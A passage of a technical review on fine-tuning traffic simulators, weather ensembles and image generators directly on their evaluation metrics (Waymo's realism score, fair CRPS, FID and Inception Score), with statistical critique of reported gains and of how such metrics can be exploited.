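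Under these assumptions, simulating an event raises the expected score of three rollouts only if the event happens to more than about 17% of road users. With the smaller smoothing constant, the threshold is about 8.5%. For common events, the simulated rate that scores best is much closer to the real rate. If an event happens to 30% of road users, the best simulated rate with three rollouts and the larger constant is 25%.

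Training on small groups thus favours simulators that leave out rare events, even where the benchmark would reward including some. That may be welcome for collisions, since most of them are labelling errors, but it would be a loss if simulators also left out rare things that people really do. The effect should be weaker in practice than in the table, because a real simulator can estimate from the scene which cars are at risk, and the KL penalty keeps it from dropping events entirely. Training on groups of 32 would remove the mismatch but would need eight times as many rollouts per scene.

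### A fixed threshold

Pei and colleagues take a simpler route with SMART-R1, a traffic simulator that they also fine-tune on the RMM. They score the simulated scene and subtract a constant:

A = r − 0.77

Training makes behaviour more probable if it scores above 0.77 and less probable if it scores below. The threshold is 0.77 because the simulator already scored about that much on average. In Williams's terms, the threshold is a constant baseline, so changing it affects only the noise in the gradient, not its average.

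Pei and colleagues prefer this to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates N rollouts of the same scene, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. They argue that averaging over a few sampled rollouts introduces bias. Subtracting the mean does little harm, since it only scales the average gradient by (N − 1)/N. Dividing by the standard deviation does more, because a scene where the rollouts differ trivially then counts as much as one where they differ a lot.

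A fixed threshold doesn't account for differences in difficulty between scenes. A car park full of stationary cars might score 0.90 whatever the simulator does, so every rollout there gets +0.13. At a busy junction, the best of several rollouts might score 0.65 and get −0.12. These errors average out over many scenes, but they are large. *RLFTSim* reports a standard error of 0.00033 over 44,097 validation scenes, which implies that scores vary from scene to scene with a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with rewards of 0.004 in the MLOO example.

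On the other hand, a fixed threshold still produces a signal when all the rollouts of a scene fail in the same way. If all four rollouts crash the same car, leaving one out doesn't change the share of crashes, so MLOO gives each a collision reward of zero. The threshold would make all four less probable if the crash lowered their scores below 0.77.

Pei and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78 and got RMM scores of 0.7735, 0.7740 and 0.7727. The score before this stage of training was 0.7734, and GRPO scored 0.7701. They say a higher threshold leaves too few positive rewards and a lower one is too lenient. But they ran these tests on 2% of the validation scenes, about 880. With a standard deviation of 0.07, the standard error of each score would be about 0.002, larger than any difference between the thresholds. They tested every version on the same scenes, which cancels some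 of that error, but the results are still weak evidence that 0.77 is the best value.

### Swapping images in and out

For FID, groups of four are out of the question, because the metric needs thousands of images. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* keeps a reference set G of 5,000 generated images and replaces a random subset g of 50 with new images g′ of the same classes. The reward is minus the FID of the updated set:

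R(g′) = −FID[(G \ g) ∪ g′]

Training normalizes the rewards of many such subsets by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then updates the generator only on the quarter of samples with the highest normalized rewards. The current generator produces a new reference set every ten steps.

This takes much less compute than generating 50,000 images for every reward, and the remaining 4,950 images keep the estimate fairly stable. All 50 new images share one reward, so it is still only a rough measure of what each image contributed. By the earlier calculation, the other 49 images together add seven times as much variation to that reward as any one image does.

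The removed images also add noise to the reward. If the 50 removed images happened to be unusually bad, FID improves whatever replaces them. While the generator still resembles the one that made the reference set, the removed and new images should contribute about equally to the variation between rewards. The choice of g is random, so this noise doesn't bias the gradient. Subtracting the score of the set without the 50 removed images or their replacements would eliminate most of the noise from the removed images, and would turn the method into a difference reward for a subset.

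The paper also varied the number of images replaced and the size of the reference set. Replacing 50 images worked better than replacing 100 or 200. A reference set of 5,000 images worked better than one of 2,500, but 7,500 did worse than either, and 10,000 did well again. The paper describes a trade-off in which a larger reference set is more representative, but the replaced subset may be too small to affect it. That would account for a single peak, but not for the drop at 7,500 and the recovery at 10,000. Variation between training runs is at least as likely an explanation.

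### The slope of the metric

In *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026) give each image its own FID reward. They train a small network to choose the order in which a fixed image generator fills in the patches of a picture. Their reward, FIDgrad, measures how fast FID would fall if the system began to produce a given image slightly more often.

FID summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its Inception features, with r for real and g for generated:

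FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

For an image with features z, let u = z − μ_g be its distance from the average generated image. Differentiating FID gives

r(z) = −2(μ_g − μ_r)ᵀu − uᵀ(I − B)u + tr[(I − B)Σ_g]

The matrix B compares the two covariances and equals the identity I when they match. The first term rewards an image for moving the mean towards the real mean, and the other terms reward it for correcting the spread.

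With a single feature, B is just σ_r/σ_g, the ratio of the standard deviations, and the reward becomes

r(z) = −2(μ_g − μ_r)u − (1 − σ_r/σ_g)(u² − σ_g²)

Suppose real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while generated images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. An image at 3 gets a reward of −4, and an image at 0, the centre of the real data, gets 3.5. The highest reward, 4, goes to an image at −1, because it does more to offset the generated images whose values are too high. FIDgrad therefore rewards an image for bringing the current set closer to the real data, which isn't quite the same as being realistic.

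This can go badly wrong when the generated images have too little variety. Suppose the generated and real images have the same mean, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. The reward is then u² − 0.25, which grows without limit. An image at u = 5 gets 24.75, although real images almost never lie five standard deviations from the mean. Adding a tiny number of such images would lower FID by widening the spread, but the formula doesn't hold for larger numbers of them.

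Erbach and colleagues limit the damage by comparing eight versions of each image and dividing the differences by the group's standard deviation, which caps any single advantage at √7, or about 2.65. The fixed generator also restricts which images the system can produce. They update μ_g and Σ_g with a running average that gives each new batch a weight of 0.001. The averages lag behind the current model, and dividing by the standard deviation distorts the gradient further, so, as they acknowledge, a given update may not lower the true FID.

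MLOO measures the effect of removing one output from a finite group, while FIDgrad measures the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of one output. For a smooth metric and a large group of N outputs, N times the MLOO reward approaches a first-order reward like FIDgrad's.

Yang and colleagues do without rewards altogether. Every operation in FID is differentiable, so their method, FD-loss, sends the gradient backwards from the metric through the Inception network and the pixels to the generator's parameters. For image i in a set of N, the gradient with respect to its features is

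∂FID/∂z_i = (2/N) [(μ_g − μ_r) + (I − B)u_i]

This is the slope of the FIDgrad reward with the sign reversed, divided by N. FIDgrad measures how much an image helps, and FD-loss finds the direction to change the image so that it helps more. In the one-feature example, the image at 3 moves left and the image at −1 does not move.

A direction for every feature carries far more information than one number per image, which makes training efficient but also makes the metric's weaknesses easier to exploit. Reinforcement learning can exploit only tricks that appear in the generator's samples, whereas this gradient follows any pixel changes that move the Inception features, whether or not people would notice them. The RMM can't be optimized this way, because its histogram bins and yes-or-no collisions provide no useful gradient.

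The obstacle for FD-loss is memory, since no ordinary computer setup can send gradients through 50,000 images at every step. A batch of 1,024 is affordable, but Inception has 2,048 features. The covariance of 1,024 images shows no variation at all in at least half of the possible directions, so the generator seems to lack variety when the batch merely lacks images. Yang and colleagues therefore compute FID from a large population and send gradients only through the current batch. One version stores the features of recent images in a queue. The other keeps running averages of the features and of their products, from which the covariance follows:

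μ_new = β μ_old + (1 − β) μ_batch

They checked the result with FDr6, which divides the Fréchet distance in each of six feature spaces by the distance for real validation images, then averages the six ratios. Only one of the six spaces is the Inception space used in training.

| Statistics used for the loss | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 | 17.06 |
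| Queue of 50,000 images | 0.89 | 10.91 |
| Queue of 500,000 images | 1.22 | 17.67 |
| Running average, β = 0.999 | 0.81 | 10.81 |

Training on FID makes FID worse when only the current batch is used. With the longest queue, FID improves a great deal, but FDr6 ends up worse than before training. The metric and the images are the same in every row, so a poor estimator alone can cause a generator to exploit the metric.

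Yang and colleagues blame the failure of the long queue on stale features from earlier versions of the generator, and say the running average works better because it gives more weight to recent images. The arithmetic doesn't support this as a full explanation. A queue of 500,000 drops every image after about 490 batches. With β = 0.999, images more than a thousand batches old still carry 37% of the weight, yet that setting had the best FID. Something about how the two methods phase out old images must matter besides the images' average age.

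### The fair score that ignored a bad forecast

Weather forecasting offers an example of a corrected estimator that opened a new gap. Forecasters run a model several times to get an ensemble, a group of possible futures, and compare it with the one outcome that occurred. A common score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. For M forecasts x_j and an observed value y, it is

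CRPS = (1/M) Σ_j |x_j − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ_j Σ_k |x_j − x_k|

The first term penalises distance from the outcome and the second rewards spread. Without the second term, the best ensemble would repeat one central forecast M times. But the double sum includes M pairs that compare a forecast with itself, and their distance is always zero. This understates the spread, so training on small ensembles favours overconfident forecasts. The fair CRPS corrects the bias by dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M².

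*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in the fair CRPS. If every forecast but one equals the observed value, the remaining forecast can take any value without affecting the score. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 10°C and an ensemble of two predicted 10°C and 40°C. The average distance from the outcome is 15, and the fair CRPS subtracts 15 for spread, giving a perfect score of 0. The ordinary CRPS gives 7.5.

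The gap is even wider with two forecasts. The fair score is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, so predictions of −20°C and 40°C would also be perfect, and training on that day's weather would not bring either forecast closer to the outcome. The score remains sound on average if the forecasts are independent draws from the same distribution, because two draws from such a wide distribution would often land on the same side of the outcome and receive a large penalty.

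Lang and colleagues, who work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, trained one version of their model with ensembles of four and a higher-resolution version with ensembles of two. They also used low-precision arithmetic, which makes exact ties between a forecast and the observed value more likely. Their repair, the almost fair CRPS, mixes the two scores:

afCRPS = 0.95 × fair CRPS + 0.05 × CRPS

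The forecasts of 10°C and 40°C now score 0.375 instead of 0, so the score penalizes the bad one during training. A little of the old bias remains. With two forecasts, the almost fair version gives 97.5% of the proper credit for spread, while the ordinary CRPS gives only half. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) trains with the same mixture, and *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes the same problem and fix.

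The repair doesn't help if the forecasts stop being independent. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied programs that correct a weather model's finished ensemble using all its members together. Such a program can learn to spread the members apart so that they straddle the outcome more often than independent draws would.

Roberts calculated the size of this effect for a simple correction that stretches or shrinks each member's distance from the ensemble mean. When the members are already perfectly calibrated and the predictable and unpredictable variation are equal in size, his formula gives the best fair score if the distances are increased by 79% for four members, or 23% for ten. This improves the score but makes the forecast less reliable. His solution is a network that corrects each member separately, using the whole course of that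 member's forecast but no information from the others.

MLOO depends on the same condition. Its proof assumes that rollout i is independent of the rest of the group, which holds for *RLFTSim* because it samples every rollout separately. If a simulator planned its 32 futures together, for example to make them differ, the proof would no longer hold, and using the score of the other 31 as a baseline could bias the gradient.

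## What training on the realism score did to traffic simulators

RLFTSim and SMART-R1 both start from SMART-tiny, a seven-million-parameter network that generates traffic much as a language model generates text. Its vocabulary is a list of half-second movements. For each road user in a scene, the network gives every movement a probability, and the simulator draws one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the simulation covers eight seconds.

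SMART-tiny first learns by imitation, predicting the next movement in recorded traffic. In simulation it continues from its own earlier movements, so small errors can add up until a car is in a situation that isn't in the recordings. Reinforcement learning on complete rollouts gives the network practice in such situations, whatever the reward is. A higher score after training can therefore come from this practice, from further improvement due to the reward, or from habits that raise the score without making the traffic more realistic.

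### The size of the gain

*RLFTSim* trained SMART-tiny by imitation for 32 passes over Waymo's 486,995 training scenes, then for one more pass with MLOO as the reward. The paper reports the RMM on three sets of scenes before and after that last pass.

| Scenes | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the validation set (8,800) | 0.7769 | 0.7818 | 0.0049 |
| Full validation set (44,097) | 0.7804 | 0.7830 | 0.0026 |
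| Test set (44,920) | 0.7824 | 0.7867 | 0.0043 |

An exact copy of the recordings scores 0.8293 on the validation sample, so training closed 0.0049 of the 0.0524 gap to that score, or about 9%. Using the gain measured on the full validation set, the share is about 5%. A simulator that doesn't know the future can't be expected to match an exact copy, so training closed a larger share of the achievable gap, though how much larger is unknown.

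The gain is more than five times its standard error, so luck in the choice of scenes can't explain it. Each average over the full validation set has a standard error of about 0.0003, which gives a standard error of about 0.0005 for the difference between two independent averages.

The comparison is even more precise because both versions ran on the same scenes. Suppose one simulator scores 0.900 on an easy scene and 0.650 on a hard one, while another scores 0.902 and 0.652. The scores differ by 0.25 between scenes, but the second simulator scores 0.002 higher on both. A paired test uses only the differences within each scene, so the variation in difficulty doesn't obscure that gap. *RLFTSim* ran this kind of test on all 44,097 scenes, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false positive, and MLOO beat both the reference model and every other reward.

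The paper doesn't explain a discrepancy in these numbers. It describes the 8,800 scenes as a random sample of the full set, and the average for a sample of that size should almost always fall within 0.002 of the full average. But the reference model scores 0.0035 lower on the sample than on the full set, while the trained model scores only 0.0012 lower. The two evaluations probably differ in something besides the scenes, perhaps the settings for drawing movements or the copy of the reference model. The gain on the sample is almost twice the gain on the full set, so the 9% figure is the more favorable one.

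The standard errors also leave out the variation that could come from retraining with a different random seed, and *RLFTSim* reports no results from repeated runs. The original SMART-tiny scored 0.7755 under the 2025 weights, and the retrained copy used as the reference model scored 0.7824. This gap is larger than the change from reinforcement learning. Part of the gap may come from the scoring program, since Waymo has refined how it measures speed, acceleration and collisions without rescoring old entries.

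Weaker simulators had more to gain. A copy of SMART-tiny trained by imitation for a single pass over the data rose from 0.7507 to 0.7642. TrafficBots V1.5, which generates continuous movements instead of drawing them from a vocabulary, rose from 0.7174 to 0.7231, so the method works on more than one kind of network. But the weaker SMART-tiny finished below 0.7769, where the fully trained copy had started, so training on the score did not make up for the missing imitation.

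### What other rewards did

*RLFTSim* repeated the training with simpler rewards. One penalised collisions and off-road driving, and another added the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between simulated and recorded positions. The paper also tracked minADE, the error of the rollout closest to the recording. Neither distance is part of the RMM. All columns except the last are for the validation sample.

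| Reward | Collisions | Off-road | ADE | minADE | RMM | RMM, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 5.67% | 15.14% | 2.59 m | 1.30 m | 0.7769 | 0.7804 |
| RMM, through MLOO | 4.53% | 14.71% | 2.55 m | 1.31 m | 0.7818 | 0.7830 |
| Collisions, off-road and ADE | 4.93% | 14.73% | 2.39 m | 1.32 m | 0.7788 | 0.7803 |
| Collisions and off-road | 4.51% | 13.95% | 2.62 m | 1.36 m | 0.7769 | 0.7786 |

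MLOO cut collisions by a fifth, almost exactly as much as the reward designed to reduce them. The features that describe how road users interact contributed 0.0028 of the 0.0049 gain in the score, and collisions have the largest weight among those features. The drop in collisions is therefore probably the main reason the score rose on this sample.

The pure safety reward reduced off-road driving by 1.2 percentage points, nearly three times as much as MLOO did, yet the RMM stayed the same on the sample and fell by 0.0018 on the full set. The map-based part of the score also fell on the full set, from 0.9167 to 0.9117. This makes sense for a metric that rewards agreement with the recordings, because Cornelisse found that 16.3% of recorded trajectories leave the mapped road at least once, and the reference model was already slightly below that rate. Her figure for collisions was 4.2%, and MLOO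 brought the simulator down to 4.53%. She counted them on training scenes with a different program, so the match may be partly coincidence, but training on the RMM moved collisions towards the recorded rate and left off-road driving almost unchanged.

With MLOO, the average rollout came slightly closer to the recording but the best one moved slightly further away, a possible sign that the rollouts had become more alike. On the full set, minADE, the best rollout's average distance from the recording, rose from 1.302 to 1.315 metres. The pattern was stronger with the reward that included ADE.

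Training on minADE worsened minADE, to 1.320 metres. The metric counts only the best of 32 rollouts, but the experiment used RLOO, which scores each rollout alone. The reward was therefore in effect each rollout's ordinary error, which shows how a team that trains on a metric can end up optimising a different one. A simulator can lower the ordinary error by steering every car towards the middle of its possible paths, but then no rollout follows a driver who turned.

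MLOO's failure to improve minADE is only weak evidence against it. As *RLFTSim* points out, a simulated car in a dangerous situation shouldn't swerve back to a recorded path just because a real car once drove there. The result is also inconsistent, since an earlier version of the simulator, which its developers entered in Waymo's 2025 contest, had a lower minADE on the test set than the base model (1.347 metres compared with 1.393).

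### SMART-R1 and the noise in small comparisons

SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 on the test set, which put it first on the 2025 leaderboard when Pei and colleagues submitted it. They first applied CAT-K, a fine-tuning method that doesn't use the RMM, then reinforcement learning on the RMM, then CAT-K again.

To choose a reinforcement-learning algorithm, they compared four on 2% of the validation scenes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions as a baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better rollout in each pair more probable. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, and their own method subtracts a fixed threshold of 0.77 from the reward. All four started from a simulator that scored 0.7734.

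| Algorithm | RMM | Change |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.7611 | −0.0123 |
| DPO | 0.7682 | −0.0052 |
| GRPO | 0.7701 | −0.0033 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.7740 | +0.0006 |

On these scenes, about 880 in all, each average has a standard error of about 0.0023, and the difference between two unpaired averages has a standard error of about 0.0033. Given these errors, only the drop with PPO is clear.

Pairing the scores by scene could change this a good deal, and the paired test in *RLFTSim* suggests how much. That test ranked the reference model above the version trained on minADE, although their averages, 0.7804 and 0.7801, are almost equal. With 44,097 scenes, a difference that small can be significant at the 0.001 level only if the differences within scenes have a standard deviation of at most about 0.026. If the two models' scores were unrelated, the standard deviation would be 0.1. If the versions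 of SMART-R1 resemble each other as closely as these two models do, the standard error of a paired difference on 880 scenes is about 0.0009.

The drops with DPO and GRPO would then also be real, but the gain of 0.0006 from the fixed threshold would still be smaller than its standard error. SMART-R1's versions probably differ from one another more than *RLFTSim*'s do, because the four algorithms moved the score much further than *RLFTSim*'s rewards did, so the true standard error is likely between 0.0009 and 0.0033. Pei and colleagues note that earlier work reached the same conclusions with the 2% subset as with the full set, which is plausible for large effects but not for differences of a few ten-thousandths.

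The test set provides better evidence for the recipe as a whole. SMART-R1 scored 0.0012 higher on it than CAT-K alone. That difference is about 2.6 times the unpaired standard error, and a paired comparison would probably make the result clearer. Multiplying each feature's improvement by its weight shows how much that feature contributed to the 0.0012.

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
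| Off-road driving, yes or no | +0.00075 |
| Four measures of movement | +0.00025 |
| Collisions, yes or no | +0.00018 |
| Everything else | +0.00005 |

So about 60% of the lead over CAT-K comes from one yes-or-no feature, the one that depends most on whether Waymo's map includes every driveway. SMART-R1 may have learned to stay on the road, or to leave it where recorded cars appear to. Either would raise its off-road term.

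### Why RLFTSim has two scores

Pei and colleagues list RLFTSim at 0.7844, fourth among the methods they compare. The 2026 paper reports 0.7867 under the same name and calls it the state of the art. Two separate changes explain the difference.

First, the method changed. The score of 0.7844 belongs to the 2025 contest entry described in the *RLFTSim* technical report. That entry used RLOO instead of MLOO, groups of six rollouts instead of four, and only 30% of the training scenes.

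The second is a change in how the score is calculated. Waymo added the red-light term to the RMM in 2025, so older entries have no value for it. The 2026 paper gives every model a perfect red-light score so that older and newer entries can be compared. SMART-tiny's actual red-light score is 0.9809. Replacing it with 1 adds 0.05 × 0.0191, or about 0.001, which raises the base model's score from the official 0.7814 to the paper's 0.7824. This adjustment accounts for about 0.001 of the 0.0023 difference between RLFTSim's two scores, and the new method accounts for the rest.

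The same correction can put all the scores on both scales. The values marked "about" are conversions, and the others come from the papers.

| Simulator | Trained on the RMM | Official score | With a perfect red-light term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-tiny | No | 0.7814 | 0.7824 |
| RLFTSim, 2025 entry | Yes | 0.7844 | about 0.7853 |
| CAT-K | No | 0.7846 | 0.7856 |
| TrajTok | No | 0.7852 | 0.7861 |
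| RLFTSim, 2026 version | Yes | about 0.7857 | 0.7867 |
| SMART-R1 | Yes | 0.7858 | about 0.7867 |

RLFTSim and SMART-R1 are tied. The 2026 paper could call its result the best because its comparison leaves SMART-R1 out.

Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but it still accepts leaderboard entries and scores them by the 2025 rules. Later entries may therefore have overtaken SMART-R1, which was first in the 2025 ranking when it was submitted.

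### Simulators that did not train on the score

CAT-K trains the network on complete rollouts without using a reward. At each step, the simulator takes whichever of the network's most probable movements stays closest to the recording. Training then makes that movement more probable, so the network learns to recover from its own small errors.

*RLFTSim* applied CAT-K to its own reference model, which gives the fairest comparison available. On the validation sample, the score rose from 0.7769 to at most 0.7810 with CAT-K and to 0.7818 with MLOO. CAT-K therefore achieved about five sixths of MLOO's gain without calculating the RMM, and it reached nearly all of its own gain within a quarter of a pass over the training scenes. The paper's abstract says that its method needs far fewer samples than such alternatives, but this comparison doesn't support that claim.

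TrajTok scored almost as high with a different method. It uses rules about which movements are plausible to change the vocabulary of movements, and it has ten million parameters instead of seven million. It scores best of the published methods on the map-based features but less well on speed and acceleration. Pei and colleagues attribute this to the rules.

A third comparison uses reinforcement learning with a different reward. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, trained a simulator called R1Sim. The reward used in training falls from 1 towards 0 as a car moves away from its recorded position, and turns negative if the car collides. Oddly, the penalty for a crash is smaller when the car is also in the wrong place, because a crash on the recorded path gets −1 while one far away from it gets almost 0.

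R1Sim still raised SMART-tiny from 0.7591 to 0.7675 on the test set, close to CAT-K's 0.7687. These scores predate the red-light term and are comparable only with each other. When it started from CAT-K instead, R1Sim gained just 0.0001. Most of the available improvement seems to come from practice with complete rollouts, and a simulator that has already had that practice gains little from more. The RMM reward adds about 0.001 beyond that, judging by the lead of both RLFTSim and SMART-R1 over CAT-K.

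R1Sim also casts doubt on the group average as the cause of GRPO's poor result in the SMART-R1 experiments. R1Sim uses the same average but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, a step it found unstable. RLOO, which raised the score from 0.7804 to 0.7821 in *RLFTSim*, also uses a group average. The division is a more likely cause than the average, though nobody has tested the two separately on the same simulator.

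CAT-K and TrajTok aren't wholly independent of the RMM. Their developers could see the score while choosing settings, and a method that lowered it would have attracted little interest. But choosing among a handful of designs optimizes the score far less strongly than training millions of parameters on it.

### Fewer collisions and a lower score

A simulator's RMM may also fall without its traffic getting worse. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) make this argument for CRAFT, a program that steers a finished simulator without changing its network. CRAFT uses a second network, trained on labelled examples of collisions, off-road driving and other faults, to rate the most probable movements at each step and make the bad ones less likely.

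Applying CRAFT to CAT-K reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, counting all moving road users, and the share with a traffic violation from 36.5% to 26.6%. But the RMM also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7189, a drop about ten times as large as the gains from training on it. Wang and colleagues say the score favours simulators that stay close to the recordings, even when the recorded behaviour makes no sense in the simulated scene. For example, a real driver may have braked for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors couldn't see. A simulator that learns from this recording may brake for no reason and score higher for it.

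The argument is sound in principle, but the paper's results suggest another cause for most of the drop. Before CRAFT, the average rollout was 3.88 metres from the recording and the best one was 1.99 metres away. With CRAFT, those distances were 3.55 and 3.34 metres. The best rollout was then hardly closer than the average one, so the rollouts must have been nearly identical. CRAFT appears to have removed most of the variety along with the faults, and a test of realism should penalise the loss of variety.

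*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder example. Its self-play policy collided in 3.6% of cases, against 6% for CAT-K, but scored lower on the RMM (0.741 against 0.766). More than half of the difference in score came from the policy's speed and acceleration, which were less like those of human drivers. Both examples show that a simulator's score depends on how Waymo weights safety against other kinds of resemblance to human driving, though they don't prove that the RMM ranked the simulators wrongly.

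### Better traffic or a better fit to the metric

The reduction in collisions is the best reason to think that training on the RMM improved the traffic. *RLFTSim* cut them by a fifth, and all three groups of features improved on every set of scenes. The paper also gives examples of scenes in which the original simulator hits a pedestrian, or pulls a parked car out in front of another, and the trained one doesn't. The scores don't look like the product of a drastic exploit either. Two simulators that never trained on the RMM came within about 0.001 of those that did, whereas a simulator that exploited a serious flaw in the metric could have scored far higher.

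The gains may reflect a better fit to the metric rather than more realistic traffic, because almost everything that improved is part of the metric. Collisions have a quarter of the weight, and because the count ignores severity, a fifth fewer collisions could mean fewer serious crashes or only fewer minor scrapes. The illustrated scenes don't settle this, because the developers chose them. MinADE, a displacement error that isn't part of the metric, got slightly worse in the full validation of *RLFTSim* and rose from 1.398 to 1.422 metres in the reinforcement-learning stage of SMART-R1.

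Cornelisse goes further and argues that optimising for a bad metric is worse than not optimising at all, but the results here don't support so strong a claim. No measure in either paper suggests that the traffic became much worse, and fewer collisions probably outweigh an extra centimetre or two of minADE. Still, the improvement over CAT-K is so small that the treatment of the red-light term, which has a weight of only 0.05, is enough to change which simulator appears to lead.

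*RLFTSim* concedes part of this point. It calls the RMM "a proxy for realism" and says the levelling-off of scores "may partly reflect inadequacies in the metric itself". Scores have clearly levelled off, with the first nine entries in the 2025 ranking within 0.0044 of each other, but they can't show whether the simulators or the metric have reached their limit. People could help to answer that by comparing rollouts from before and after training. *RLFTSim* dismisses human ratings as a source of rewards because ranking one simulation can take more than 40 seconds, but at 40 seconds each, a test with a thousand judgements would take only about eleven hours.

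## What training on FID did to image generators

Training on the RMM raised RLFTSim's score by less than one per cent, which is too little to reveal much about the metric. Scores have changed much more in image generators, where training on FID cut one model's score by three quarters. Researchers then evaluated the same pictures with measures not used in training. Some improved along with FID, while others became much worse.

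### How FID and FDr6 compare pictures

FID relies on Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. Just before assigning a category, the network converts each picture into 2,048 numbers, called its features. The first term of FID is the squared distance between the average features of the generated images and those of the real training images. The second, the covariance term, compares the two sets by how much their features vary and which features vary together. With a single feature, this term is (σ_g − σ_r)², the squared difference between the standard deviations of the generated and real sets.

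In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) trained an existing generator to lower FID and observed how individual pictures changed. A headless dog gained a head, but in some runs it gained two. They suggest that if one of Inception's features responds to heads, a generator that draws too few can lower FID by drawing more. The average number of heads is the same whether every dog has one or half the dogs have two and the rest have none. FID's covariance term should reflect some of that difference, but evidently not enough to prevent two-headed dogs.

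FDr6 is the average of six ratios. Yang and colleagues calculate each ratio with a different network and scale it so that real validation images score 1. Besides Inception, the networks are ConvNeXt-v2, a newer network of the same general design; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images; and SigLIP2 and CLIP, which learned to match images with text.

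A ratio of 2 doesn't establish that images are "perceptually twice as far" from the training set, as Yang and colleagues claim. The Fréchet distance is a squared quantity, so doubling the gap between two means multiplies it by four, and nobody has shown that equal ratios look equally bad to people. The six ratios also contribute unequally to the average. For pMF-B, the small generator in most of their experiments, SigLIP2 and CLIP supply two thirds of the total before training and Inception only 2%. All six ratios depend only on means and covariances, so they share the weakness that Vashist and colleagues showed with their two pentagons.

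### Scoring better than real photographs

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs get an FID of 1.68 against the training images. The largest generators that Yang and colleagues trained on FID got 0.72, and generators that other groups trained in the usual ways had already scored as low as 1.01. People still preferred the photographs when they compared them with generated pictures, even though a lower FID is supposed to mean more realistic pictures.

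Generated data can get a lower, and therefore better, Fréchet distance than real data. Suppose real data consist of a single number that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fresh sample of 100 real values won't match those figures exactly. On average, the error in its mean adds about 0.010 to the Fréchet distance and the error in its standard deviation adds another 0.005, for a total of 0.015. Now take a generator that returns −1 or +1 with equal probability. The mean of 100 such values is off by just as much on average, but their standard deviation is almost exactly 1 every time. The generator therefore scores about 0.010, better than the real sample, even though it never produces a value near 0, where real values are most common.

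An FID below 1.68 therefore means that a generator's images match the mean and covariance of the training set's Inception features more closely than new photographs do. When two generators both score below 1.68, comparing their FIDs is little help in judging which makes the more convincing pictures.

### Early training on Inception metrics

Before FID became standard, many researchers used the Inception Score, which is based on the network's guesses about the category y of each picture x:

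IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

The Inception Score is high when the classifier network is confident about every picture and the pictures cover many categories. It ranges from 1 to 1,000 and is calculated without real images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) illustrates the problem with two overlapping classes of numbers, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. A generator that produces only plus and minus infinity gets the best score, higher than the real data, because those values leave no doubt about the class.

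Lee and Seok (2020), in *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks*, report that Barratt and Sharma trained a generator directly on the Inception Score and reached 900.15, while real pictures from the same small dataset, CIFAR-10, score about 10. The generated pictures looked like noise. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) describes specially designed noise images that score above 135.

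People trained on the metrics despite these warnings, but the early attempts limited what the metric could influence. *AutoGAN* (Gong, Chang and colleagues, 2019) used the Inception Score as a reinforcement-learning reward for choosing a generator's layout. The generator's parameters still came from ordinary adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and the generator learns to fool it. The chosen layout reached an FID of 12.42 on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.7 for a hand-designed generator built from the same kinds of parts. FID wasn't the reward, but it relies on the same Inception network as the Inception Score, so it is only a partly independent check.

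Lee and Seok trained the generator's parameters on a version of the Inception Score, with three precautions. They kept the usual adversarial loss and added the score to it, calculated the score with MobileNet instead of the Inception network, and did not reward the generator for exceeding the score of real images. Their generator reached 10.36 on the standard Inception Score, which it had not trained on.

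Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added FID to the adversarial loss, which lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from 21.8 to 11.5. When they removed the discriminator after 1,000 steps, the generator began to produce unrealistic artefacts. Glow, a different type of generator that has no discriminator, also produced them when they trained it on FID and likelihood together. Their explanation is that the discriminator learns to detect artefacts that FID misses. They also advised researchers to label any model trained on FID, so that nobody would compare its score directly with those of models that were not.

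They computed FID from batches of only 128 images, whereas Yang and colleagues found that even batches of 1,024 made FID worse. The models' different starting FIDs probably explain the different results. At an FID of 22, a crude estimate can still move the model in roughly the right direction, but at 3.3, the estimation error from a small batch can be larger than the flaw that training is meant to correct.

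### Training on FID alone

The generator pMF-B has 118 million parameters and produces an image in a single pass through the network. Yang and colleagues trained it further with FD-loss. The table shows its ratio in each feature space before this further training, after the best run, and after the run that calculated FID from a queue of 500,000 mostly outdated images.

| Measure | Before training | Best run | Outdated queue |
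|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.93 | 1.26 | 2.17 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 9.49 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 19.57 |
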